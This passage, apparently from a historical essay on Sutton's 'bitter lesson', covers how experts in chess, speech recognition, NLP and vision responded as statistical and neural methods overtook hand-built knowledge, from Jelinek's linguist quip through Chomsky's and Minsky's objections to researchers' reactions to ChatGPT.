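Other experts accepted the result at once. Drew McDermott of Yale had told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted his mistake and argued against those who denied that the machine was intelligent at all. He compared them to someone who says an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Herbert Simon, who had co-written an early selective chess program, said in 1996 that Deep Blue had to count as a thinker because it combined enormous calculation with a sense of where to look (The Spokesman-Review).

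Sutton's phrase therefore fits only some of the chess researchers. He attributes two objections to them, that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people play differently. Both were true, but neither was a reason to expect a program that imitated people to play better chess.

### "Every time I fire a linguist"

The most famous insult to the losing side is Fred Jelinek's joke that every time he fired a linguist, his speech recogniser got better. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* notes that the exact wording and date are uncertain. Jelinek himself remembered a milder version, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". He seems to have said it in December 1988, at a workshop on evaluating language programs, in a talk on measuring the quality of grammars.

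The researcher who blogs as hal wrote after Jelinek's death that he had more or less denied the firings in his 2009 talk (hal, 2010, *Very sad news*). In the printed talk, Jelinek doesn't mention the joke. He says IBM lent the speech group three linguists in 1972, and they later returned to their own department. In 2004 he had used a prize lecture partly to correct the impression that he disliked linguists.

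Jelinek's behaviour supports what he said. He commissioned a treebank because he was sure that a grammatical model would beat trigrams. Mark Liberman, a linguist who knew him, recalls in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (myl, 2010) that Jelinek's favorite adjective for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman took this as a sincere challenge to do better. In a comment on hal's post, Bonnie Dorr, who studied the structure of meaning, says Jelinek once asked her to analyse the sentence "John usually came home on Saturdays". She gave a quick outline, and he made her start again and write out every detail on his whiteboard.

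The joke was half right about his group's results. Adding parts of speech to the language model did not help, but the group did benefit from phoneticians' knowledge that a sound changes depending on the sounds around it.

### Changes of mind

Kenneth Church, whose 1988 tagger helped turn language processing towards statistical methods, had resisted them ten years earlier. In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman recalls meeting him in the late 1970s, when Church was writing a thesis at MIT on using grammar to recognise speech. Liberman suggested that he collect transcriptions and use them to attach probabilities to his rules. Church joked that this was possible but wrong, and quoted one of his professors as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

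In computer vision, Jitendra Malik of Berkeley was a skeptic before 2012. He told Geoffrey Hinton that only results on the photographs vision researchers used as tests would convince them. AlexNet met this condition, which was fair because success with small images of digits was weak evidence of success with photographs. Malik attended the workshop where Hinton's group presented the result, and people there were impressed but wondered whether other groups could reproduce it. He then helped develop R-CNN, which extended the success to object detection.

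According to a report on CVPR 2015 published on cur.at, papers on convolutional networks had once been hard to publish at the conference, but a paper now had little chance unless it at least compared its method with such a network. Three years after his letter, LeCun gave a plenary lecture at the conference, titled "What's Wrong with Deep Learning?"

### New work for experts

Experts also found work that the learned methods needed. Some of it began as an answer to John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had chaired ALPAC, the committee that ended most American funding for machine translation. In a 1969 letter, Pierce criticized speech recognition too. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and from which nobody learned anything.

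Liberman credits Jelinek with the idea of answering this complaint by comparing algorithms on the same data, using a metric fixed in advance. Charles Wayne adopted the idea for the speech program he started at DARPA in 1986, at first mainly to reassure skeptics. Many researchers said the frequent tests made them feel like they were back in kindergarten. But the tests gave newcomers a clear task and the data to attempt it, and gave funders evidence of steady progress.

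Statistical methods still needed people to design the tests and label the data. According to Jelinek, the IBM linguist Ezra Black organised the committee that designed the standard measures of parsing accuracy. Black's own grammar later lost to the statistical parser SPATTER on this kind of test. In 1987, Jelinek persuaded DARPA that the United States needed a large shared collection of language data. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which still distributes such data.

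Fei-Fei Li changed her approach in a similar way in computer vision. In 2004 she and two colleagues published a method for learning a category from only a few pictures. She later built the ImageNet dataset, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call the "essential missing ingredient" in the success of neural networks.

After 2018 many language researchers turned to studying what trained networks had learned. They nicknamed the work "BERTology", and a 2020 review by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky already covered more than 150 studies. Christopher Manning, who had spent years building statistical parsers, helped look for grammatical trees inside BERT. Researchers in this area drew their questions from linguistic theory, although they no longer used it to build language systems.

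### Objections that a generation forgot

Church changed his position a second time. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, he argued that his generation had succeeded so completely that students no longer learned the valid objections to its methods. He concentrated on the critics Pierce, Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky.

Chomsky's first objection was that an n-gram model cannot connect words more than a few places apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", a trigram model predicts the verb from only "the cabinet", so it will probably rank "is" above "are".

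His second objection also applies to hidden Markov models and other methods with a fixed number of states. English allows a sentence inside a sentence, as in "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S can be any sentence, including another of the same form. Each opening needs its own ending, so a program has to keep count of the openings. A program with ten states cannot distinguish all eleven counts from zero to ten, so it must treat two of them alike and will accept the wrong number of endings for at least one.

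Minsky and Seymour Papert showed what a *perceptron*, a network with a single layer of weights, cannot do. It adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on:

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* is at least 0.
2. With one input on, the answer should be yes, so each weight must be greater than *t*.
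3. With both on, the total is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The perceptron answers yes, which is wrong.

Church thought it had made sense for his generation to collect the easy gains first, because attempts to handle rare long-distance connections usually broke more sentences than they fixed. But he expected the easy gains to run out, and he wanted the next generation to know the limits of that approach.

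Church was right about the limits, but the solution was a more powerful kind of learning rather than a return to rules. One hidden layer solves the perceptron's problem, and attention lets a transformer connect "keys" to "are" across any distance within the text it can take in. Chomsky's second objection still holds in theory, since Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle unlimited nesting. It matters less in practice because, as Church notes, real text rarely nests such clauses more than two or three deep.

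Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas similarly objected in 2014 that nobody could cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. The first neural translation networks did compress each sentence into one vector, but attention soon replaced this approach.

These critics identified what a particular type of model could not represent, and researchers who built a different type could use the criticism. Forecasts about what machines would never do have a worse record. Pierce wrote in 1969 that a general "phonetic typewriter" was impossible unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language. By the 1990s, companies were selling dictation programs that had far less of both. Yuille and Liu (2018) wrote that people often told them deep networks could never do things, such as estimate depth, that the networks had already done on standard tests. Their own doubts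 concerned a specific weakness. Objects can combine in so many ways that no set of test pictures covers them all, so a high score may hide failures on unusual scenes.

### Language researchers after 2015

In his 2015 essay *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning wrote that deep learning had hit the main language-processing conferences like a tsunami, but had not yet cut errors in language tasks as dramatically as in speech and vision. This was accurate at the time, though BERT appeared only three years later. He advised colleagues to welcome the new methods but stay focused on language itself, because their field was defined by its problems rather than its tools.

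In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*). Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, though respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would. About half thought that linguistic structure would be necessary, which was also more than respondents had expected. Researchers therefore overestimated how far their field had accepted the strong reading of Sutton's lesson. The statement about scaling was extreme, so researchers could reject it without expecting hand-built grammars to return.

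Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for its 2025 oral history *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*. One of them was Chris Callison-Burch, who had shown in 2006 that the BLEU metric underrated SYSTRAN, a rule-based translation system. When he got early access to GPT-3 in 2020, he tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day when ChatGPT came out.

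Most of these researchers had trained neural networks for years, so they had not relied on hand-built knowledge the way grammar writers had. Each of their systems handled one task, and a more general learned system replaced many of them at once.
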